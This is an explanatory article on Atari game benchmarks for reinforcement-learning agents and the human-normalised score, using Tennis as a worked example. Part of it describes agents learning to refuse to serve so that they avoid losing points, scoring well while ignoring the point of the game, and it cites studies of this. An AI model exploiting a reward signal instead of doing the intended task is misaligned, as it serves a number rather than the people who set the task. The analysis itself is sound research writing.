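# Human-level scores on Atari games: how agents are compared with people, and why Tennis is a difficult case

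## The Atari games as a test of learning agents

Since 2012 artificial intelligence researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977, to test learning agents, which are programs that start out knowing nothing about a game and improve by playing it. They run the games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The 2012 tests compared the agents' scores on selected games with those of a human beginner. Since 2015 the usual measure has been the human-normalised score, on which random play is 0 per cent and the average result of one professional games tester is 100 per cent. The meaning of 100 per cent varies from game to game. Tennis is a difficult case because the tester lost at it, so an agent can score above 100 per cent and still lose the match.

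### Learning to play Pong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards without being shown the right move. One example is Pong, a simple table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's own program controls the left. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists six actions: stay, move up or move down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset.

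At every step, the agent receives the screen and picks an action, and the game returns a new screen and a reward. In Pong, the reward is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 otherwise. An episode is one game, from reset to finish, and the agent's score is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Pong scores lie between −21 and 21.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so that the score rises. This is difficult because rewards come late. The agent wins a point many actions after the stroke that won it, and the reward does not show which actions mattered.

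Many methods estimate the value of each action, which is the sum of future rewards the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a trained agent in the middle of a rally. While the ball is on its way to the agent's paddle, all actions have a value of about 0.7. When the paddle later has to move up to meet the ball, "up" keeps its high value but "down" falls to −0.9, because going down would now lose the point. After the hit, the values keep rising and approach 1 as the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen. An agent with accurate values needs no separate plan, because it can take the action with the highest value at each step.

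Later rewards count for less in that sum. A discount factor, a number below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Mnih and colleagues used 0.99, with about 15 decisions per second of play. A point one second away is then worth 86 per cent of an immediate point, a point ten seconds away 22 per cent, and a point a minute away practically nothing. The final score is not discounted. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents nevertheless tend to play better when they learn to maximise the discounted sum, which gives them a reason not to put off scoring.

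An agent that always takes the action it currently values most may never find out that another one is better. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action it values most. This is enough in Pong, because random play occasionally wins a point that the agent can learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports an average Pong score of −20.7 for random play, slightly above the minimum of −21. In a game where random play never wins anything, epsilon-greedy exploration may give the agent no success to learn from.

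### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that turns Atari cartridges into tasks of this form. It runs on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The agent receives screens of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. It can send 18 different actions, since the joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button that is either pressed or not. The game runs at 60 frames a second in real time, and the emulator can run it about a hundred times faster. The reward is normally the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, though the programmers define it separately for each game. An episode starts at a reset and stops when the game ends or when it reaches a frame limit, if the researcher sets one.

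Bellemare and colleagues argued that a set of tests for general ability should be varied enough to support a claim of generality and interesting enough to represent problems that might come up in practice. It should also come from an independent party, because researchers who invent their own tests may unintentionally favor their own methods. The Atari library seemed to meet all these conditions. It holds more than 500 original games, including shooters, puzzles and sports, which their makers designed to challenge human players, with no learning algorithm in mind. The console is also simple, with 128 bytes of working memory, which made progress feasible.

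Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune a method on a few training games and then run it once on games not used for tuning. They tuned on five games and tested on 50 others, which they drew at random from 123 candidates. Their results showed why separate test games matter, because one of their methods, which detected objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the others.

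Later practice was less strict. Machado and colleagues found that some teams had chosen their settings using the entire suite of games and others had tuned them for each game, which weakens any claim to generality. They also cautioned that a high score does not always mean progress, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards over and over while ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

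The games were made for people, which further complicates the comparison between people and agents. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) uses the example of Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Newcomers get good at it quickly, partly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn this too, and it makes up for the handicap with far more practice than any human tester would tolerate.

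### The deep Q-network

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made the Atari games famous as a test of learning agents. Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in February 2015. Q is the customary letter for an action value. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table with one value per screen and action, so DQN estimates the values with a neural network. Much of its design serves to keep those estimates stable.

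DQN first shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, because a single screen of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, whose first three layers slide small filters across the image to pick up local patterns. A layer of 512 units follows, and then one output for each available action, which estimates that action's value. The agent takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. It holds the chosen action for four frames. During training, epsilon fell from 1 (entirely random play) to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there.

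Each step leaves behind a record: the screens, the action, the reward and the screens that followed. DQN keeps the latest million of these records in a replay memory and trains on small batches that it draws from the memory at random. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and training on them in order would pull the network towards whatever the agent happened to be doing at the time. Random draws avoid this, and they also let the agent use each experience several times. For every record in the batch, training moves the network's estimate for the action taken closer to a target:

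target = r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the screens that followed. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available next. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r. Over millions of batches, this rule passes the value of a point back from the moment of scoring to the stroke that won it.

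The minus sign in Q⁻ marks the target network, an older copy of the main network. DQN refreshes this copy periodically, every 10,000 steps in the settings that van Hasselt and colleagues list. Without the copy, each update would shift its own target, because raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise it for the similar screens that come next. The estimates can then oscillate or grow without limit. When Mnih and colleagues switched off parts of DQN to test them, performance fell each time. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, it fell severely without replay.

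Atari scores range from single points in Pong to tens of thousands in other games. During training, Mnih and colleagues clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that the same agent design and learning rate would suit all games. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1, but in games whose rewards vary in size, the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

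Mnih and colleagues chose their settings by an informal search on five games and then used them for all 49. They trained a separate network for each game, so the training method was general, but no single network could play all 49. Each network learned from 50 million frames, which amounts to 200 million frames on the console because DQN processes only every fourth one. That is about 38 days of continuous play, whereas the human tester practised each game for about two hours.

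DQN did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues counted its play as "human-level" if it reached at least 75 per cent of the tester's score on the human-normalised scale, which it did on 29 games. With a threshold of 100 per cent, the number drops to 23, according to the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues reprint, because H.E.R.O., Q*bert, Ice Hockey, Up and Down, Fishing Derby and Enduro all fall between the two thresholds. Tennis is among the 23. DQN's normalised scores range from about 2,500 per cent in Video Pinball to 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points.

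Five years later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on every game in a larger set of 57. The best earlier agents had beaten it on 51 and 52. Researchers still use the score. *ANO* (2026), which introduces a new training method, takes its random and human reference scores for nearly all games from the DQN paper. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) also sets random play at zero and a human reference at one.

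### Sets of 49, 57 and 26 games

Mnih and colleagues chose 49 games because results from comparable earlier methods existed for them. Van Hasselt and colleagues added eight more later in 2015: Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reported averages over all 57 that November, and the set, now usually called Atari-57, became the standard for full-scale comparisons. The extra games made the test harder. Three of them (Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris) are among the six games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues name as examples of long-delayed rewards or difficult exploration.

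Atari-57 is still in use. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for all 57 games, while *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) covers 56 because its version of the software lacks Surround. Tennis is in both the 49-game and 57-game sets.

Tennis is not in the third common set, the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, which measures how fast an agent learns. An agent gets 100,000 steps per game, or 400,000 frames. That is one five-hundredth of what DQN had and a little under two hours of play, close to the tester's practice time. Agents would have failed at many games with so little training, so the designers kept games on which existing methods, or their own, already did better than random play.

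As a result, the list includes only one of the six hard games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues name, Private Eye, and leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Venture, Skiing and Solaris. Some difficulty remains. Freeway gives no reward until the agent has crossed a whole road through traffic, and two of the four agents that Lu and colleagues retrained on the 26 games scored zero there in every test episode. Still, the set favours games in which rewards come early. An average over Atari 100k therefore cannot be compared with an average over Atari-57, and it does not include Tennis.

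## How the human-normalised score is calculated

The human-normalised score compares an agent's average score in a game with the averages of a random player and a human tester in the same game. Researchers measure their own agent's average, but most take the other two from tables that DeepMind published in 2015 or from later versions of those tables. The percentage therefore depends on how well one person played as well as on how well the agent plays.

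### The human tester

Mnih and colleagues had a professional games tester play on the same emulator as their agents, at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score was the tester's average score over those episodes.

The tester could not pause, save or reload the game, so could not undo mistakes. The sound was off because the agents received none, and Mnih and colleagues therefore describe the sensory input of person and agent as equal. The match was only rough, because the tester watched the game in full colour while DQN worked from small grey images of every fourth frame. DQN's test was similar in length to the tester's, with 30 episodes of up to five minutes each.

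An earlier comparison, in the 2012 paper on the ALE, used a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. Bellemare and colleagues reported the beginner's average score over five episodes of each of five games. They included these scores to give readers a sense of how well their agents played, and stated that they were not meant as an accurate human benchmark.

The beginner and the tester had very different average scores. On a scale where the tester's score is 100 per cent, the beginner would get about 20 per cent in H.E.R.O. (6,087 points against the tester's 25,763), 9 per cent in Zaxxon (820 against 9,173) and less than 1 per cent in Seaquest (156 against 20,182). In Boxing the beginner lost by two points on average, slightly worse than random play.

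When agents reached "human level" depends on which person they are compared with. One of the 2012 methods, BASS, recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the screen and learned from pairs of these observations. It beat the beginner in all five games, so if Bellemare and colleagues had set the beginner's score at 100 per cent, agents would have passed that mark on those games three years before DQN.

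### The random player

The zero point also depends on how fast the random player acts. Mnih and colleagues had it pick a new action ten times a second and hold that action in between. This is about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and they found that it avoided misleading baseline scores in a handful of games. When they tried a random player that chose a new action on every frame, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5 per cent in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six.

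Other random players have produced different scores. In the shooting game Atlantis, the random player of Bellemare and colleagues (2012) averaged 33,058 points, while the one in the DQN comparison averaged 12,850. The human tester averaged 29,028, so using the 2012 score as the zero point would have made the tester worse than random. The difference between the random players probably has some cause other than how often they chose actions. The 2012 player chose a new action on every frame, but Atlantis is not among the six games in which Mnih and colleagues found that this speed mattered.

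An agent that plays worse than random gets a negative percentage. This happens in practice because a badly trained agent can keep repeating harmful behaviour that a random player would break out of by chance.

### The formula and the 75 per cent threshold

Bellemare and colleagues had already described the general form of the calculation in 2012. It takes a low and a high reference score for each game and measures how far the agent's score is above the low one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. The difficulty is choosing the references. Bellemare and colleagues first tried using the random-play score alone as the unit. This failed in Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, so agents with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands.

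A second option was to scale scores to the range covered by 37 very simple players, such as one that always presses the same button. In Tennis, the best of these players scored 0 by not playing, so the top of the scale was a tie with the opponent. A third option was to rank the learning methods against each other, but then the best method gets the top score even if it plays badly, as in Venture, where the top method scored far below a human.

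A human reference solves that problem and brings others. Bellemare and colleagues pointed out that people often play without trying to get the highest score, and that they bring knowledge to a game that is hard to give to an agent. They suggested that one could include both an expert and a beginner. Mnih and colleagues used only the professional tester:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

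The denominator is the gap between the human tester's score and the score from random play. An agent that covers the whole gap gets 100 per cent, and one that covers half gets 50 per cent.

Mnih and colleagues described play at or above their 75 per cent threshold as broadly comparable with the tester's or better. In games against an opponent, an agent can reach that threshold and still lose where the tester won. Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint scores showing that the tester won at Ice Hockey by 0.9 goals on average and DQN lost by 1.6. In Fishing Derby, a contest between two anglers, the tester won by 5.5 points on average and DQN lost by 0.8. DQN's normalised scores were 79 and 94 per cent, so both games counted as human-level.

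People can also easily forget the threshold when they repeat the result. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) presented Gorila, a system that trains DQN on many machines at once. They say in the introduction that Gorila outperformed the human professional on 25 games, and explain in the results section that these are the games with scores of 75 per cent or more. In their table, only 19 of the 25 are above 100 per cent.

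### Tennis as a worked example

In Tennis an agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. The match is a single set, and the final score lies between −24 and 24. A player reaches 24 by winning six games without losing a point. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list scores of −23.8 for random play and −8.3 for the human. The gap is 15.5 points, so each point an agent gains adds about 6.5 percentage points to its human-normalised score.

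| Tennis score | Meaning | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| −23.8 | Random play | 0% |
| −22.8 | One point better than random | 6% |
| −12.2 | The 2015 threshold for "human-level" | 75% |
| −8.3 | The tester | 100% |
| 0 | As many points won as lost | 154% |
| 24 | The best possible result | 308% |

A raw score of 0 in Tennis gives a human-normalised score of (0 + 23.8) / 15.5, or 1.54. An agent can score 0 without winning a point if it never puts the ball into play.

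The percentages are high because the tester lost. The tester's average score was −8.3, meaning that the game's built-in opponent won about eight more points per episode. Any higher score is above 100 per cent, and an agent could lose by 12 points and still meet the 2015 definition of human-level play. If the tester had won by 8.3 points, the same formula would give 74 per cent for a score of 0 and 149 per cent for a perfect match.

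In several games, including Tennis, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so a score of 0 is a draw with the built-in opponent. The formula converts a draw to a different percentage in each game. The table uses the random and human scores from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Tester | A draw with the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | −1% |
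| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 59% |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 61% |
| Ice Hockey | −11.2 | 0.9 | 93% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | 154% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | −38.7 | 173% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 845% |

In the first four games, an agent that matches the tester also beats the opponent. The tester lost in Tennis, Fishing Derby and the basketball game Double Dunk, and an agent can score well above 100 per cent in these games and still lose. In Double Dunk, the extreme case, an agent can lose with a score of 800 per cent.

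### Small gaps between the tester and random play

The tester was barely better than random play at Double Dunk, so the formula divides by a very small number. That number is smallest under a test condition called human starts, which begins each test episode from a position in a person's game and counts only the points scored after that. Van Hasselt and colleagues give −16.0 for random play and −14.4 for the tester under this condition. The gap is 1.6 points, so each point in the game changes the human-normalised score by 62.5 percentage points.

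Nair and colleagues had already tested DQN this way. Van Hasselt and colleagues reprinted its scores and added those of Double DQN, an improved version, first with DQN's settings and then with adjusted ones. In Tennis, the three agents scored −21.6, −6.4 and −0.3, which the formula turns into −350, 600 and 981 per cent. All three lost on average, though the best came close to a draw, a real improvement over DQN. A reader who saw only "981 per cent of human" would not expect a losing score.

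Such a small gap also makes the result sensitive to how well the tester played. If the tester had scored one more point in Double Dunk, the 981 per cent would have been 604 per cent. In Tennis, one more point for the tester would have lowered the normalised value of an agent's score of 0 only from 154 to 144 per cent.

The distortion remains when agents win. Agent57 won by nearly the same average margin in Tennis (23.84 points) and Double Dunk (23.93 points), but its human-normalised score was 307 per cent in Tennis and 1,933 per cent in Double Dunk.

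In Video Pinball, the gap between the tester's score and the random score can be negative. With human starts, random play averaged 20,452 points and the tester 15,641. Dividing by a negative gap would give better agents lower percentages. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced a way for DQN to repeat its most instructive experiences more often, ignores the minus sign in the denominator. Better agents then get higher percentages, but the tester's own score becomes −100 per cent instead of 100. Nair and colleagues left the game out of their chart of human-normalised scores because of the negative gap.

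With ordinary starts, the tester beat random play at Video Pinball by 17,298 points to 16,257. The normalised score is divided by this small lead, which is why DQN's is about 2,500 per cent. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list a human score of 17,668 for the game and a random score of 0, which give Agent57's 992,341 points a normalised score of about 5,600 per cent. If the random score were the 2015 figure of 16,257 instead, the result would be about 69,000 per cent.

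### Different versions of the tester's scores

The human score for Tennis varies between papers. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who state that they use the DQN paper's reference scores, give −8.9, as do Nair and colleagues. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give −8.3. With human starts, the human score is −6.7 and the random-play score is −21.4. An agent that scores 0 has a human-normalised score of 160 per cent using −8.9, 154 per cent using −8.3 and 146 per cent using the human-starts scores. The human tester loses in all three cases, and the choice between them makes little difference to the normalised score for Tennis.

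Other games changed far more between the 2015 table and the later one, although the random scores for these games stayed the same. DQN's original scores show the effect:

| Game | Tester, 2015 table | Tester, later table | DQN with the 2015 table | DQN with the later table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −8.9 | −8.3 | 143% | 138% |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 94% | 172% |
| Boxing | 4.3 | 12.1 | 1,708% | 598% |
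| Seaquest | 20,182 | 42,055 | 26% | 12% |

The most striking change is in Fishing Derby, where the tester wins in one table and loses heavily in the other. As a result, the same DQN play scores below the tester with one baseline and far above with the other. Longer episodes could explain why some human scores rose, as in Seaquest, where a good player can keep collecting points, but they would not easily explain why the Ms. Pac-Man score fell from 15,693 to 6,952.

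Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same reference scores. Raw game scores avoid this problem, and most of the papers list them in an appendix.

### What the score leaves out

The human score is one person's average, and the formula does not account for differences between people, so it cannot be used to work out what share of players an agent would beat. Those differences can be large. In Seaquest, the beginner of 2012 scored less than 1 per cent of the tester's result. The labels for the human score are also confusing. Mnih and colleagues write of a "professional human games tester" and Nair and colleagues of a human expert, while the table of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues has the heading "Average Human". That heading may mean an average over episodes, but it is easy to read as the score of an ordinary person.

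The score is also a poor guide to skill above the tester's level, because the gap between the tester and perfect play varies widely from game to game. In Skiing, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for the best possible run, so a perfect result is worth 108 per cent. It is worth 118 per cent in Pong, 308 per cent in Tennis and 833 per cent in Boxing. An agent with 105 per cent is close to perfect in Skiing but loses by seven or eight points in Tennis. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may underestimate what people can achieve, and some researchers have compared agents with world records instead.

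The percentage also doesn't show who won. In Tennis, even the raw score may not show this, because it counts points, while a set is decided by games. A player who wins six games by four points to two and loses four games without scoring a point takes the set 6–4 with a score of −4. An average over many matches can also mix wins with heavy defeats. The tester's episodes stopped after five minutes, so some of those matches may not have had a winner. Researchers would have to count the sets an agent wins to find out how often it beats the built-in opponent, and the formula does not require this.

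Some papers also report a capped score, which treats everything above 100 per cent as 100. Capping keeps a few huge percentages from hiding failures on other games, but in Tennis it means that a losing agent and a winning one can both score 100 per cent. Agent57 averaged 23.84 in Tennis, and MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, averaged 0.00, yet both have a capped score of 100 per cent.

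## Why an agent in Tennis learns not to serve

A player who never puts the ball into play during a match of Tennis scores 0.00, the same as MuZero's average. Researchers noticed agents not serving as early as 2012 and were still describing this behavior in 2019. Agents learn it because play does not proceed until the player serves, and a beginner who serves loses nearly every point.

### The rules and the rewards

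Activision released Tennis in 1981. The Farama Foundation's *Tennis* page, in the current ALE documentation, describes a match between an orange player controlled by the agent and a blue player controlled by the computer. The match is one set, won by the first side to take at least six games with a lead of two. At 6–6, play continues until one side is two games ahead. Each game is scored as in ordinary tennis, so a player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win it.

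The player must press the fire button to serve at the start of every point. The Farama Foundation warns that an agent that only sends the "do nothing" action never scores.

Players seem to return the ball automatically, without pressing a button. The agent in *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Barbu, 2019) supports this, since it returned the ball by moving to a chosen spot. The paper also quotes the game manual's most important instructions for play. A stroke depends on where the player stands and where the ball meets the racket. A ball that hits the centre of the racket goes straight, and one that hits the edge goes off at an angle. Shots from close to the net are shorter and can have the sharpest angles. The manual advises players to aim their shots out of the opponent's reach.

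The agent receives +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, with no extra reward for winning a game or the set. Reward clipping leaves these values unchanged, as it does in Pong. Huang and Barbu confirm that the maximum score is 24, for six games of four points each.

### Doing nothing as the best simple policy

Bellemare and colleagues tested five learning methods in 2012 and compared them with three simple players. One acted at random, another repeated a single action for the whole episode, and the third did the same but made 5 per cent of its moves at random. For the last two, they published the result for whichever action worked best in each game.

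Learning beat all three simple players in 40 of 55 games, but not in Tennis. There, the random player scored −24.0, the worst possible result, while the player that repeated one action scored 0.0 and the learning agents scored −0.1 or −0.2. Bellemare and colleagues explained that the best policy did better than the others by "essentially refusing to play". They added that Tennis is awkward for a learner because winning a single point takes fairly elaborate behaviour, while very simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing any.

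An agent that never serves could keep a Tennis match going forever, so the ALE has an optional frame limit to stop such matches.

Machado and colleagues agreed in 2017, writing that many simpler agents learn that staying put is the "myopically best policy", meaning the best one for an agent that considers only its present skill. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde likewise wrote that random exploration in Tennis brings far more negative reward than positive, so the agent learns not to serve. They added that a time limit on the match does not solve this problem.

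### The break-even point

Suppose the agent wins a point with probability p once it has served. It gets +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so on average the serve is worth

p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

Refusing to serve is worth 0. Serving is therefore the better choice only if the agent wins more than half of its points.

A random player falls far short of that. Its average score in the later reference tables is −23.8. If it loses 24 points per match, it must win about one point in every five matches. Its chance of winning a point, p, is then about 0.8 per cent, and a serve is worth −0.98. The random player of 2012 scored slightly lower, at −24.0.

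An agent that gradually gets better at Tennis still scores less than one that never serves, until it wins as many points as it loses. For example, an agent that wins one point in four will win eight points in a match where it loses 24, for a score of −16. That is much better than random play, and the kind of gradual practice that works in Pong might produce it, but an agent that never serves scores 0. The learning agent therefore has a reason to stop serving at every stage between −24 and 0.

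The same arithmetic applies to the human tester, whose average score was −8.3. If the tester also lost about 24 points per match, p was about 40 per cent, and the tester would have scored higher by never serving. Presumably the tester kept playing because the task was to play tennis, but an agent that learns only from the reward is given no such instruction.

Bad odds alone do not stop an agent from learning. Agents learn Pong well, although random play there scores about −20.7, which means that it wins roughly 1.4 per cent of the points, hardly more than in Tennis. One likely reason is that an agent in Pong cannot avoid losing points by refusing to play. In the tests of Bellemare and colleagues, the best player that repeated a single action scored −21.0 in Pong, so standing still loses every point, and the agent can only improve its score by hitting the ball. Pong is also the simpler game,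 so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that the option of refusing to serve accounts for much of the difficulty in Tennis.

A rule added to the two-player version of the game, in which two learning agents play each other, supports this explanation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Tennis* page, a player who receives the ball and does not serve within three seconds loses a point, and the timer restarts. The rule is meant to keep one player from stalling indefinitely. A player who refuses to serve for a minute loses 20 points, so even a player who loses every rally does no worse by serving. The single-player game, which is used to compare agents with people, has no such timer.

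### How the refusal develops during training

The steps below derive this process from DQN's update rule and leave out the details of any real training run.

Training begins with random play. Half of the 18 actions press the button, so an agent that makes 15 random decisions a second has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of going a full second without pressing it. The agent therefore serves often, and it loses almost every point. The update rule passes the −1 for each lost point back to the serve, and the estimates for the nine actions that press the button fall below zero.

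Waiting brings a reward of 0 and leads to another screen on which the agent can wait again, so its target is 0.99 times the best estimate on the next screen. Once waiting is the best action there, its value must equal 0.99 times itself, which is true only if the value is 0. The estimate for waiting therefore moves towards 0, while the estimates for serving stay negative.

Meanwhile epsilon falls, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate more often. Any of the nine actions without the button avoids a serve, so the agent can wander around the court or stand still without losing points.

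The learning is working correctly at this point, because the agent's estimates are right for a player who loses nearly every rally. The estimates would change if the agent played better, but it can improve only by playing, and it doesn't serve because it estimates that serving will lead to a lower score.

### What an agent must learn before it wins points

To win a point, an agent must serve, work out where the opponent's return is going, get there in time, and hit the ball back. In most rallies it must return the ball several times to beat an opponent that rarely misses. The reward comes only when the point ends, and an agent that has mastered everything except beating the opponent still gets −1.

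Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018), in *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, name the opponent's strength as a main reason Tennis is difficult for an agent. Even if the agent hits the ball, the opponent can return it, so positive rewards remain rare. Activision advertised this strength on the game's box, inviting buyers to test their reflexes against "the very tough computer pro" (text reproduced on the catalogue page *Tennis (Atari 2600, Cartridge) Activision*).

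A simple model shows how little partial skill is worth against such an opponent. Let the opponent miss any ball with probability b, and let the agent return any ball with probability a. The agent serves. It wins at once if the opponent misses; otherwise the ball comes back, and if the agent returns it, both sides are where they were after the serve. The chance of winning the point is then

p = b / (1 − a(1 − b))

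The random player hardly ever returns a ball, so its win rate of 0.8 per cent, or one point in 121, is an estimate of b. Putting this estimate into the formula gives the following values.

| Balls the agent returns | Points it wins | Value of serving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | −0.98 |
| 50% | 1.6% | −0.97 |
| 90% | 7.7% | −0.85 |
| 99% | 45% | −0.09 |

Learning to return half of all balls improves the value of a serve by only about 0.02. The agent breaks even when it returns 99.2 per cent of them. These figures are illustrative, because the model assumes that every shot is equally easy for the opponent, whereas a good player can place the ball to make it harder to return. If well-aimed shots make the opponent miss one ball in five, the agent needs to return only three out of four to break even. This result is consistent with the manual's advice to aim out of the opponent's reach. But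 aiming is another skill, and an agent can hardly begin to practise it before it reaches the ball reliably.

The controls add to the difficulty, because Tennis uses all 18 actions where Pong needs only six. Carr and colleagues treat the larger number of actions as a separate exploration problem, since the agent has to move forwards and backwards as well as sideways to cover the court. If the button does nothing during a rally, as the manual's account of strokes suggests, nine of the 18 actions duplicate the other nine. An agent that starts from pixels does not know this and has to learn a value for each. Random moves also tend to cancel one another out, so random play seldom keeps the agent moving the same way for the many decisions in a row it needs to reach a ball on the far side of the court.

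The players also change ends several times in a set, so an agent must work out which figure on the screen it is controlling, as Carr and colleagues point out. The change probably also reverses the meaning of some actions. "Up" takes a player at the bottom of the screen towards the net, but should take a player at the top away from it. What an agent has learned at one end would then be partly wrong at the other. An agent that stops serving in the first game never reaches a change of ends, so any further practice is from one side only.

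These obstacles made training take longer. Carr and colleagues trained their agents for 80 million steps in Tennis, twice as many as in the simpler games Pong and Breakout. Some agents started from scratch, and others started with a network prepared using Pong or Breakout. All of them needed long training before their scores began to rise.

People could start with an easier version of Tennis. The manual, as Huang and Barbu quote it, suggests that beginners play for a while in slow motion, in game 3 or 4 on the cartridge, with the difficulty switches in the easier position. Agents normally start in the default game at full speed. Before 2017 the ALE offered only that game, according to Machado and colleagues, who introduced a version with a choice of modes. The Farama Foundation now lists a second mode for Tennis, which may well be the manual's slow-motion game for one player, though the page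 does not describe it.

### The effect of delay

The break-even calculation treats a point as if it ended the moment the agent served. In practice a rally takes time, and the discount factor shrinks the reward at the end of it. With the usual factor of 0.99, losing the point 30 steps after the serve counts as −0.74, and losing it after 150 steps, or ten seconds, counts as −0.22.

An agent therefore benefits from prolonging a rally, even if it eventually loses the point. Discounting encourages an agent to score quickly, and it should also encourage the agent to delay losing. This could help learning, because the agent gets some credit for returning the ball before it has ever won a point. In the example, keeping the ball in play for 120 more steps raises the value of the serve from −0.74 to −0.22. The final score does not reflect this gain, because a lost point counts in full however long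 the rally lasted.

However, delaying a loss can only raise its value toward 0, never above it. Refusing to serve is the extreme case, in which the loss never comes.

Discounting can also raise the break-even point. If winning takes longer than losing, a win counts for less than a loss. This seems likely against an opponent that returns nearly everything, while an unskilled agent can lose by missing the first ball. With T_win and T_loss for the number of steps from the serve to a win or a loss, serving pays only if

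p · 0.99^T_win > (1 − p) · 0.99^T_loss

Suppose that a loss comes after 50 steps and a win after 150. The agent would then have to win more than 73 per cent of its points, rather than more than 50 per cent, for a serve to have a positive value. No one appears to have measured these times in Tennis, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

However, discounting is only a minor reason that agents don't serve. Bellemare and colleagues used a factor of 0.999, at which a loss 150 steps away still counts as −0.86, and their agents' scores also stayed close to 0. With either factor, a serve that almost certainly leads to a loss has a negative value.

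An agent has reason to avoid serving only if it can predict that it will lose the point. In the same 2012 work, a search program tried out possible sequences of actions on a copy of the game before each move, but it could look only about a third of a second ahead. It averaged −23.8 in Tennis, no better than random play. The lost point was probably too far ahead for the program to detect, so serving looked as harmless as waiting. The learning agents did better because their value estimates at the moment of the serve took the later loss into account.

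### Accidental serves

An agent that has learned not to serve can still serve by accident if it uses epsilon-greedy exploration, because half of its random actions press the button. It will probably lose any point that starts this way, because it has hardly practised rallies. Its final score can therefore be slightly below 0.

The 2012 player that repeated one action but made 5 per cent of its moves at random averaged −0.3 in Tennis, whereas the player without random moves scored exactly 0. The difference is consistent with accidental serves losing points, but it is smaller than one would expect. With 12 decisions a second, a five-minute episode contains 3,600 decisions, of which 180 are random, and about 90 of those press the button. If each press had lost a point, the player would have lost the set long before time ran out, so most of them evidently did not. The game may ignore a brief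 press at certain moments, or some rallies may have been long. Bellemare and colleagues do not discuss this.

DQN lost at Tennis by about 2.5 points on average, which is listed in the 2015 table as 143 per cent of the tester's level. The average alone cannot show whether the agent rarely served, and then only by accident, or whether it played many close rallies.

Accidental serves also help the agent, because each one gives it a little practice. The amount of practice depends on how many button presses start a rally. If few do, DQN's replay memory makes it harder for the agent to learn. The memory's million records cover about 18 hours of play, and once the agent has refused to serve for that long, most of them show a motionless ball. Random batches from this memory would then contain few strokes from which the network could learn to play better.

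### The difference from games without any reward in reach

Tennis often appears in the same lists as Montezuma's Revenge. Both games have sparse rewards in the sense that random behaviour almost never succeeds, but they stop an agent in different ways.

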